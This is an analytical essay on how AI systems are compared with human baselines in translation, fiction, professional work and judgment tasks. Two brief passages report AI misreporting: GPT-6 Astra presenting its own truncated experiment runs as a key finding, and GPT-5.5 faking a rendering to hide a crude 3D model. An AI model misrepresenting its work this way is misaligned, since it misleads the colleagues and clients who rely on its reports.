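Translation software has improved greatly since these disputes. WMT's 2025 competition used harder texts, all of them original, and asked raters to mark the errors in each passage before scoring it from 0 to 100 in the context of its document. Professional agencies supplied the human translations. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, reported that the human translation ranked first or tied for first in only six of the 15 language pairs that had one. Google's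 Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in ten.

| Language pair | Raters | Human | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 5 experienced translators | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 40 professional translators or linguists | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English–Chinese | 39 professional translators or linguists | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| English–Russian | 6 selected workers from an online platform | 70.5 | 83.4 |
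| Czech–German | 1 annotator from a university group | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English–Maasai | 4 selected workers from an online platform | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The type of rater may still matter. Professional translators or linguists rated six of the 15 pairs, and the human translation came first in five of them. Workers from an online platform or members of a university group rated the other nine, and the human translation came first in only one. But the pairs also differed in language, translation agency and partly in scoring method, so the raters may not be the reason. Icelandic and Estonian, where human translators did best, have less text for models to learn from. And the professionals who rated English–Chinese placed the human translation behind at least nine machine translations.

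The Maasai result shows that parity with a human translator does not guarantee a good translation. Gemini scored slightly higher than the human translator, but both scored below 10 out of 100, and Kocmi and colleagues consider translations into this language largely unusable. They also caution that the agencies' translations were not necessarily free of errors and were checked less thoroughly than a published book or a sworn document. The 2025 results therefore support the claim that the best models match or beat ordinary agency work for many major languages, but they are much weaker evidence about how models compare with the best translators.

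Scoring translations by their errors can also undervalue good writing. A researcher with translation experience rated part of the English–Serbian output again, marking especially idiomatic passages as well as errors. The human translation had come sixth in the official ranking. It was among the top three when translations got credit for idiomatic passages, though Gemini remained clearly ahead.

A translation that wins with one group of professional raters may not win with another. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had other professional translators rescore 97 passages from the English–Japanese test, where the human translation had been the sole winner. When the raters saw one translation at a time, the human version came fifth out of ten, with 75.5 points against Gemini's 80.4. When they saw three side by side, it came third, with 81.3 against 83.2. The researchers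 recommend showing three because the raters then agreed most. Even so, two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 17 points on average, so Gemini's small lead does not establish that it was better, though the study does undermine the earlier human win.

People still do much better than AI models on sentences chosen to be difficult. For *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), more than 300 contributors submitted texts that most leading models mistranslated, along with a correct translation and rules for recognizing the mistake. In "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses, though holders of a men's record are men. On the 911 texts selected for testing models, the best of 29 systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied all the rules for about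 40%.

The human translations passed nearly every time because the organizers accepted only examples whose human translation passed. A fairer comparison comes from 22 bilingual raters who scored 317 of the examples, first without the rules and then with them.

| Translation | Score without the rules | Score with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors' own | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |

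The raters scored the two translations 4.4 points apart before they saw the rules and 22.7 points apart afterwards. They may have overlooked mistakes at first, as the raters who judged single sentences in 2018 did, or the rules may have led them to give one detail too much weight. Either way, how much raters know about a text's pitfalls can affect their ratings more than which of two strong translations they read.

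The contributors were mostly not acting as professional translators, and they picked each text because models failed on it, so the result does not describe everyday translation. The models could usually produce the right translation once they were told what to watch for. When the researchers put the rules into the prompt, models passed 89.8% of the time on average, compared with 7.3% without them. The models tested date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones may recognize more of these problems unaided.

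Comparisons with people who translate from scratch may become rarer. For its 2026 competition, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to prepare the human versions by correcting machine output, and planned to have no human versions for many language pairs. The instructions for a related task, also from WMT (2026), describe the remaining references as machine translations that people had corrected or that software had selected. A tie between a system and a corrected machine translation suggests that the corrections made little visible difference, but it does not show how the system compares with a person translating from scratch.

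## Ordinary readers and trained readers of fiction and poetry

In studies of creative writing, the comparison group may be students, bestselling novelists or even Shakespeare, and the raters may be members of the public or professional critics. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) sorted six earlier studies by comparison group and type of rater. AI writing was rated higher than human writing in the two studies with ordinary readers, although one of these compared it with famous poets, and lower in the two with literary experts.

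### Critics and early language models

Both expert studies tested models that are now long out of date. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) started from 12 short stories in *The New Yorker*. The researchers reduced each plot to one sentence, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a new story from that sentence. Ten experienced writers applied 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity to the 48 stories. The models' stories passed only a tenth to a third as many tests as the *New Yorker* stories.

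The models had a harder task in one respect, because they had to work from someone else's plot. The magazine's editors had also selected the human stories for publication, with no similar selection from the models' attempts.

*Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) compared the prize-winning novelist Patricio Pron with GPT-4. Each made up 30 film titles, then wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for each of the 60 titles. Six critics and literary scholars scored the texts from 0 to 3 without knowing who had written them. Pron averaged 1.94 for creativity, about twice GPT-4's score. For originality of style he averaged 1.70, against 0.36 for GPT-4 in Spanish and 0.63 in English.

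The titles also affected the scores. GPT-4's score for original style was 57% higher when it worked from Pron's titles than from its own. Pron disliked GPT-4's titles and tried to write something unexpected from them, and his creativity score was 9% higher with them. The contest is good evidence that Pron wrote better synopses than the GPT-4 of early 2024, but a result from one novelist doesn't show how novelists in general would compare.

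### What the public preferred

In the poetry study in the 2025 review, Porter and Machery (2024) showed 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet and five that GPT-3.5 had written in that poet's style. People correctly guessed whether a poem was human or AI 46.6% of the time, slightly but significantly worse than chance. In a second experiment, readers rated the AI poems higher on several qualities, including rhythm and beauty. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) points out that these readers were not poetry scholars.

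In August 2026, *TIME* and *The Guardian* covered a similar experiment with short stories, *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, each of 1,682 adults read one of six stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were.

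About 280 readers rated each story, so the ratings of these six stories are fairly precise. But three stories are a tiny sample of human fiction, and one dull story could account for much of the difference.

Another 905 people read one human and one AI story on the same theme and guessed which one a human wrote. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. The 39% result is below chance, which suggests that readers noticed a difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

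Better-known authors have not done better with the public. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes how the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence tested eight stories of about 350 words on readers. The human ones were by Lawrence and three other novelists, who according to Lawrence (2025) have sold around 15 million books between them. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reports that 964 people voted and that AI wrote three of the four highest-rated stories, including the winner. Lawrence expects that the humans would have won easily with novellas of 20,000 words. The novelists were working at an unfamiliar length, for readers who, Lawrence notes, like books and tend to give very short stories low ratings. In a much smaller test, *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) found that 20 readers slightly preferred two stories by ChatGPT-4o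 to one by Alberto Moravia, a renowned Italian author.

In one study, by contrast, ordinary readers slightly favored the human stories, even though amateurs wrote them. Appel, Malecki and colleagues collected 100 stories from students and 100 from ChatGPT, and gave each of 380 people one story to read. Readers found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining but felt less absorbed in the AI stories, apparently because the AI stories used fewer personal pronouns. Because the study used so many stories, its result is less likely than the Villanova one to depend on a few unusual texts.

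| Human writers | Readers | Study | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known poets | Public | Porter and Machery | AI |
| Authors of three short stories | Public | *Bot or not* | AI |
| Four successful fantasy novelists | Fantasy readers | Lawrence | AI |
| Alberto Moravia | Public | Farrell | AI, slightly |
| 100 students | Public | Appel and colleagues | Humans on absorption, otherwise a draw |
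| Writing students | Writing students | Listed by Marco and colleagues | Roughly a draw |
| *New Yorker* authors | Experienced writers | Chakrabarty and colleagues | Humans |
| Patricio Pron | Critics and scholars | Marco and colleagues | Humans |

The type of reader predicts the result better than the writer's fame does. But the texts also differ from row to row, and the studies with experts used older models than most of the other studies. A study can separate the effect of the reader from the effect of the text only if both kinds of reader judge the same passages.

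### Two groups of readers, one set of passages

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran such a test in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. They paid the writers $75 a passage and set no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages by the author being imitated. In a separate condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

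The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The MFA writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage:

| AI system and question | MFA writers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted: which is better written? | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
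| Fine-tuned: which is better written? | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned: which is closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |

When the models were prompted, the two groups reached opposite verdicts on the quality of the same passages. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI's writing, ordinary readers by a wider margin.

The percentages in the upper two rows are calculated from the study's odds ratios, which are easy to misread. When MFA writers judged the style of the fine-tuned models, for example, the odds ratio was 8.16. That sounds like eight choices of the AI passage for every choice of the human one. But the study also gives the probability of choosing the AI passage as 74%, which is fewer than three to one. The ratio is the square of the ordinary odds:

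(0.74 / 0.26)² ≈ 8.1

Reversing this calculation converts the odds ratio of 0.13 for the prompted models' writing quality into shares of 27% for the AI and 73% for the humans.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), another report on the experiment, gives a higher figure for the humans, with experts preferring their writing in 82.7% of cases. That is 124 of the 150 pairs, so it probably counts the majority verdict of the three experts who judged each pair, not their individual choices.

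Both versions of the experiment compared AI with writers aged 25 to 35, most of them still early in their careers, who were imitating authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, not with those authors themselves. The fine-tuned models had trained on everything the author being imitated had published, while the writers had 20 excerpts and whatever else they happened to have read. A fairer test of skill would have given the writers a few months with the complete works. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one passage, which the researchers paired with three human ones. All the models date from 2024, so the experts' dislike of prompted AI may not extend to current systems.

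### Why the two groups disagree

When readers in the MFA experiment had to explain their choices, members of the public mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, and often wrote that a passage was "easier to follow". The MFA writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, and how imagery and sentence structure served the meaning. Porter and Machery suspect that ease of reading mattered in poetry too. Their readers may have liked the AI poems because they were simple, and mistaken the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI.

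Marco and colleagues looked for the same pattern statistically in 101 readers' judgments of 1,471 stories. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes of mood, and trained a small model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer. The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly non-experts, cared most about readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes and the emotional course of the story. But the data came from five separate collections, none of which had both expert and non-expert readers, so some of the difference between the clusters may come from the stories they read.

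A plot twist that surprises an occasional reader may be one an editor sees every week. *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a storytelling tool for writers, reports that writers who have examined AI fiction complain of clichés, missing subtext, and predictable endings with a moral.

The fine-tuning experiment offers some evidence that trained readers object to such habits. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages. The more confident it was that a passage came from AI, the less often MFA writers chose that passage, but its confidence hardly affected the public's choices. The detector flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned models' passages, and the MFA writers' resistance to AI text largely disappeared. The density of clichés explained about 16% of the link between detection and preference before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. Clichés are thus only part of the explanation,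 but the change after fine-tuning shows that these experts did not favor human writing as such.

Readers need to see several AI stories to notice that they repeat themselves, for example by ending with the same reconciliation. Most members of the public in these experiments saw only a few texts, while each critic in the Pron contest read 60 synopses by GPT-4 and got better at recognizing its style along the way. In the Villanova study, people who said they knew AI systems well were better at telling the stories apart, but people who said they knew literature well were not. This suggests that having read a lot of AI text helps more than knowing literature. If so, the public may become more critical of AI stories as it reads more of them.

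Better prompts may not make a model's stories less alike. *The AI Fiction Paradox* cites a study in which expert prompts changed the conventions that a story followed, but did not reliably make the plots seem more varied. To test for sameness, readers would have to compare a whole collection of stories by one model with a collection by one or several human authors.

### The effect of the author's name

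Participants in the MFA experiment judged the writing blind, but people usually know, or think they know, who wrote what they are reading. In the Villanova study, the researchers told half the readers that a person had written their story and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Stories labelled as human scored about 3% higher. If the effects of text and label add up, AI stories would still have scored about 3% higher on quality than human stories when both were labelled correctly.

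The penalty for the AI label has appeared in many other experiments. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes one in which the label lowered ratings whether a person or a machine had written the story. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports on five experiments with poems and stories by ChatGPT. Readers rated both lower under the AI label, whether the stories were about people, animals, aliens or robots.

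Language models react to authorship labels too. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, with versions by GPT-4. They asked 556 people and 13 language models which version better captured a given style, and sometimes swapped the labels. Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (2025) reports that both people and models showed a strong bias based on perceived authorship. Researchers who use a model as a rater should therefore hide the authors' names from it as well.

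Some readers may rate a story lower because they think AI wrote it and still want to finish it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people read the beginning of a story labelled as human or AI-generated, then measured how much money and work they would put in to read the rest. The AI label lowered the ratings but not the amount of money or work readers were willing to put in.

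Whether researchers should hide the author depends on what they want to know. A blind test is the right way to find out whether a model can write as well as a person. A publisher who must disclose the use of AI needs to know how readers respond to the label. It can also be reasonable to care about the author. A reader who values a memoir of grief because somebody lived through it loses something on learning that nobody did, even though the text hasn't changed.

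### Whose verdict should count

The best argument for asking experts is that they notice real features of a text that other readers miss. They also agree with each other more. When MFA writers judged the quality of passages by people and prompted models, their agreement (kappa) was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the public. Two MFA writers would choose different passages in roughly a quarter of pairs, and two members of the public would in almost half. The public's 57% preference for AI is therefore only a small average tendency.

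Consistency does not make the experts right. Enjoying a sentimental ending is not an error in the way that missing a mistranslated word is. The MFA writers had learned their standards in similar programmes, and such standards change. Chakrabarty and Dhillon recall that American writing programmes taught "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s, and "find your voice" in the decades after. Experts from another country or period might agree with each other just as much but prefer different passages. Even these 28 writers disagreed often enough that a single expert judge would be a poor basis for a claim about quality.

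Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred AI passages in the blind test. Many no longer trusted themselves to tell good AI writing from human writing, and some came to believe that the value of writing lies in the process and the intention behind it. That may be a sound view of why people write, but they adopted it after learning their results, and it would make any comparison of the finished texts irrelevant.

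The case for ordinary readers is that most fiction is written for them. In a quiz by *The New York Times*, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. A company that sells light fiction has little reason to care that critics would have chosen differently. But choosing between two short passages differs from buying a book and finishing it. Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. Buyers may have disliked the books or suspected that AI wrote them, or the sellers may have put less effort into editing and promoting them.

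The two groups also answer different questions. A literary prize is meant to reward what trained readers admire, so its organizers should ask trained readers. A magazine that wants to know whether its subscribers would accept AI stories should ask the subscribers, preferably after they have read a year's worth of such stories.

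## Better than a professional's work, or good enough to use

Even when professionals do the work and other professionals judge it, the verdict depends on what question the judges answer. Suppose a consultant and an AI system each write a report on whether a client should buy a small hotel. A rater could score the AI's report on a preference scale, a checklist or an acceptance scale.

A preference scale is a blind comparison of the two reports, so the result is relative. The AI can win because the consultant's report was unusually poor, or lose with a report the client would happily have paid for.

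With a checklist, the rater scores the report by the share of required points it covers. The rater doesn't need the consultant's report. If every point counts equally, a report that covers nine of ten points scores 90%, even if the missing point is how much to offer for the hotel.

On an acceptance scale, graders decide, yes or no, whether the client would take the report as finished work. A report without a price would fail, however good the rest is.

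A checklist becomes an acceptance scale when a report must cover every essential point to pass, and scores drop sharply. A writer who covers each of ten essential points 90% of the time, independently, produces a complete report only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The freelance marketplace Upwork uses this kind of rule. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, the company took 322 jobs that human freelancers had completed and clients had accepted. Expert freelancers then wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and sorted them by importance. Work that misses a critical criterion does not count as complete.

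### A blind comparison with experienced professionals

OpenAI's best-known test of paid work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), uses a preference scale. It compares AI models with professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. The professionals had an average of 14 years' experience, and fewer than 10% of applicants were selected. They wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished piece of work for each, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The tasks took about seven hours on average. These professionals were probably stronger than the typical employee, and they had the further advantage of setting the tasks themselves.

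For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation saw the request, any attached files, and unlabelled work by the human and the models. They ranked the work and explained their choices, which took over an hour per comparison. Each model made three attempts at every task, and three people graded each attempt. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders agreed 71% of the time, counting half credit when only one of them called a tie, and chance alone would produce at least 50% on that measure.

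The headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the model's work was better than the professional's or as good. In the original study, the top score was 47.6%, by Claude Opus 4.1. By February 2026 it was 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, and stronger models have come out since. Brand and Burnham list wins and ties separately for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so it is possible to calculate what other rules would have produced:

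| How ties count | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2, extra-high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| As successes (the headline figure) | 74% | 71% |
| Not at all | 70% | 63% |
| As half a success | 67% | 60.5% |
| As failures | 60% | 50% |

The Pro version is ten points ahead on outright wins but only three on the headline figure, because the other version tied more often. Brand and Burnham still prefer to include ties. On some tasks there may be little room to improve on the professional's work, so even a perfect system could only tie.

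When ties are included, however, a score of 50% no longer means parity. If two equally good professionals tied in 21% of comparisons, each would win 39.5% and be "as good or better" in 60.5%. Both versions of GPT-5.2 score well above parity after accounting for their own tie rates, so they beat the professionals by any of these rules. Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6%, was further from parity in 2025 than its score suggested.

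### What happened to the losing work

A model's work can be good enough to use even when a professional's is better. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work on the tasks where it had lost to a professional's. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis. About 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use. Roughly 48% were acceptable but weaker than the professional's work, and in the remaining 23% the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better.

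So only about 29% of the losing work was unusable. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% in the study's cost analysis, which leaves at most 61% losses:

0.61 × 0.29 ≈ 0.18

A model that beat professionals in 39% of comparisons may therefore have produced usable work about 82% of the time. This assumes all its winning work was usable, which nobody checked. The 82% figure also doesn't account for the harm from the catastrophic cases, which can outweigh many small savings.

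The choice of scale also changes how much time an employer could expect to save. Patwardhan and colleagues considered someone who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task by hand if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

Professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average and 109 minutes to review the model's work, while GPT-5 needed less than five. With a win rate of 39%, the expected time is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. That calculation assumes the professional redoes every task the model did not win. If the professional redoes only the 18% of tasks where the model's work was unusable, the expected time falls to about 185 minutes, a saving of more than half. The second figure is closer to what an employer who needs only usable work would see, provided reviewers reliably catch the bad work.

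Graders' preferences also depend on appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original study partly because of its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its layouts and correct its errors, its win rate rose by five percentage points. As with summaries, separate scores for content and form would have been more informative.

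### Work that a client would accept

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 240 freelance projects, such as animating a product, drawing a floor plan or arranging a song. Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours there and sold the researchers samples of past jobs. The projects had taken them 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5.

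Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and choose one of three levels:

1. The AI's work does not satisfy the brief as well, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the second level and is better overall.

The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority of three evaluators placed at level two or three. The researchers first tried checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

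On this scale, the AI's work has to be acceptable and also satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's does, so it is unclear how evaluators should rate a logo that is adequate but slightly weaker. The evaluators also know which work is human, unlike the graders in OpenAI's study.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but the first systems failed almost everything, so agreement would be high even by chance. If evaluators each accepted 3% of projects at random, they would still agree on about 94% (0.97² + 0.03²). Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI systems' work becomes more complex.

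In October 2025, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest published results, which are 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from about 11% to 20%. Clark's *Import AI 464* (July 2026) gave an earlier figure of 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, that figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing.

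### Why the two scores are so far apart

GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in 71% of comparisons on GDPval, but in 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Most of that gap almost certainly comes from the tasks rather than the rubric, though the exact shares can't be calculated because nobody has graded the same work by both methods.

The two rubrics are more alike than their descriptions suggest, since both compare the AI's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success. Judging by the ratings of GPT-5's losses, OpenAI's scores would probably have been higher if it had asked only whether the work was usable. Asking whether work is acceptable is therefore not always a stricter test than asking which work is preferred.

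Evaluators' comments on the freelance projects also point to the tasks, because they describe work that would fail on any reasonable scale. In the original study, 36% of the AI work was incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files, with some overlap. Some systems delivered eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes.

A more lenient judge would not have closed the gap either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. The automated judge accepted more partly because it could not operate design software well enough to inspect the files. For a bathroom redesign, for instance, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a rendering of its crude 3D model, and a rater has to open the model to notice. But even 17.9% is far below the 71% that an older model achieved on GDPval.

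The main difference between the tasks seems to be the kind of output. GDPval is mostly research and writing that usually produces text or office documents. The freelance projects mostly involve images, video, sound or 3D models, which language models handle less well. The projects also take people about four times as long, but that is probably not the main reason models do worse on them. Models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, but their success rate on the freelance projects was no lower for projects that took people longer.

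The results also depend on the AI systems' working conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first round of freelance tests gave the systems one hour per project and little relevant software. With more time and better tools, Claude Opus 4.5 still reached only about 4%. Fable 5 later had up to 24 hours per project, a budget of $150 and a second AI agent to criticize its drafts. Some of the increase from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore comes from better conditions, but it is hard to tell how much without testing the older models under Fable 5's conditions.

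High scores on GDPval also do not mean that a model can do a whole job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that models reached parity on GDPval soon after its release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. People in real jobs often have to find out what the task is, but GDPval's prompts give the model nearly all the context it needs. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their usual length. Brand and Burnham expect that professionals whose tasks AI can do this well will spend more time delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

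### An employer tests its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, avoided some of these problems by using tasks from its own work. Its October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a checklist of the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. The score is the share of requirements met, but only a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

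The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% and failed every task by the stricter rule. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A colleague who relied on the report would have drawn the wrong conclusion, however many other requirements it met.

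In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of six models met the employee standard on any task, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This result is less bad than it sounds. Epoch had removed a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, models will keep failing the remaining ones, no matter how much of Epoch's work they take over.

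### High marks and missing points

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, August 2026) applied several scales to the same answers. For the study, 47 business experts wrote 413 questions about decisions that European executives face, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 points that a good answer should contain. Two experts graded every answer without knowing which model had written it. They marked each checklist point as met, partly met (counted as half) or missed, and ranked the answers. They also scored five qualities from 1 to 5: knowledge of the field, fit with the local market, reasoning, communication, and how practical the advice was.

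Fable 5 did best, averaging 4.14 across the five qualities. Because the scale starts at 1, that is about 79% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest. Yet its answers met only 61.9% of the checklist points, so the experts gave good marks to answers that missed more than a third of what the question's author considered essential.

In one question, for example, the head of a German grocery chain wants a one-page memo that recommends one of three ways to expand. The checklist includes the political risk of job cuts and a comparison of labour costs with and without entering Italy, neither of which the question asks for. The two graders gave one model's memo averages of 4.2 and 1.8 for the five qualities, but they nearly agreed on the checklist, giving it 2 and 1.5 points out of 8. Across the study, too, graders' checklist scores were more closely correlated (0.52) than their scores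 for the five qualities (0.29). A checklist makes graders more consistent by making them all apply one person's view of what matters.

For 33 questions, the researchers also asked the authors to write an ideal answer, which other experts graded blind alongside the models' answers. An answer "solved" a question if it averaged at least 3 for the five qualities and met at least 60% of the checklist. On these questions the results were:

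| Measure | Human experts | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the five qualities (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 4.04 |
| Checklist points met | 94.9% | 54.8% |
| Questions solved | 92.4% | 39.4% |
| Ranked first of seven answers | 74.2% | 9.1% |

The second and third rows suggest that Fable 5 was far from the experts' level, though someone who reported only the first row could say it was close.

The checklist exaggerates the human lead, however, because the same people wrote the questions, the checklists and the answers, so they knew exactly which points would count. They also revised their questions or checklists, about 30 times on average, until a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the points. This selected for points that language models tend to leave out, and no similar process selected for points that people leave out.

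The rankings are stronger evidence than the checklist scores that the experts' answers were better, since graders could prefer an answer that did badly on the checklist. But the graders could see the checklist, and it may have influenced their choice. The study shows that an expert who knows what the questioner wants can write a clearly better answer than Fable 5 did from the question alone. We don't know how well another expert would do with only the question.

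### Would other people pass?

A common reply to such results is that many people may also fail to meet an employer's standard. The calculation with ten essential points applies to people too, because someone who meets each point 95% of the time would meet all ten in only about 60% of tasks. So people's work has to be judged by the same standard before a failure to meet it can count as falling short of human level.

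On the Remote Labor Index, the freelancers' work is the standard, so it passes by definition. It was also selected, first by the freelancers, who chose which old projects to sell, and then by the researchers, who kept fewer than half of the 550 they collected. If a second freelancer given the same brief would pass only 60% of the time, Fable 5's 15.8% would be about a quarter of the human rate. That gap is still large, but smaller than the one between 15.8% and 100%.

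GDPval grades human work, because every comparison includes a professional's work. But it doesn't compare two professionals with each other, so we don't know how often equals would tie. Nor did anyone rate the professionals' work as acceptable, bad or catastrophic. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time saved ignore the possibility that the human work is also unsatisfactory.

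Epoch's summary of its October test includes no scores for employees on the same requirements. Hong and colleagues write that such work would have been rejected or revised if a human had submitted it, but revision is normal in office work. An employee whose first draft meets 80% of the requirements gets comments and fixes the rest. A fair comparison would grade employees' first drafts before anyone had commented on them, or give the models a round of comments too.

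The human score matters little to an employer who only wants to know whether a model's work is usable. A floor plan with the wrong measurements is useless even if half of all freelancers would have made the same mistake. The score matters to an employer deciding whether to give the job to the model or a person, and anyone who claims that the model is, or is not, as good as a professional needs it.

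## Judgment tasks where people disagree

People who grade essays, label comments as abusive or compare two research plans cannot look up the right answer, so researchers often evaluate AI models on these tasks by measuring agreement. If a model agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, the researchers call its judgment human-level. The comparison group's verdicts then serve as both the human baseline and the standard for scoring the model.

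The method also matters outside grading and labelling, because researchers increasingly use AI judges to score other AI output, as King and Worthington did with peer reviews.

### Two claims from 2023

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 and a group of people, mostly graduate students, compare pairs of chatbot answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85% of pairs, and two people agreed with each other on 81%. The choices weren't scored against correct answers, so the result means GPT-4 predicted one person's choice about as well as another person did. The study also found that AI judges could favour the first or the longer answer.

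*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers at labelling tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by the author's stance. ChatGPT's labels were correct about 25 percentage points more often. A label counted as correct if it matched the one that two trained research assistants had both chosen, and the comparison left out texts on which the assistants disagreed. This is good evidence that ChatGPT labelled clear cases more like trained assistants than the crowd workers did. But it can't show whether ChatGPT was as good as the assistants, whose labels were correct by definition, or how it handled the texts they disagreed on.

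ChatGPT also gave the same answer in two runs more often than the two assistants agreed with each other. This consistency doesn't show that its answers were accurate, since a model that misapplies a category in one run will probably misapply it in the other.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Percent agreement is especially misleading when one label is rare. Suppose three people check 100 comments for abuse. Each flags 10, and any two of them flag 4 of the same comments, so they agree on 88 (4 that both flag and 84 that neither does). A program that never flags anything agrees with each person on 90, so it would look better than human.

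Krippendorff's alpha, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for this. It compares the raters' disagreement with what chance would produce:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

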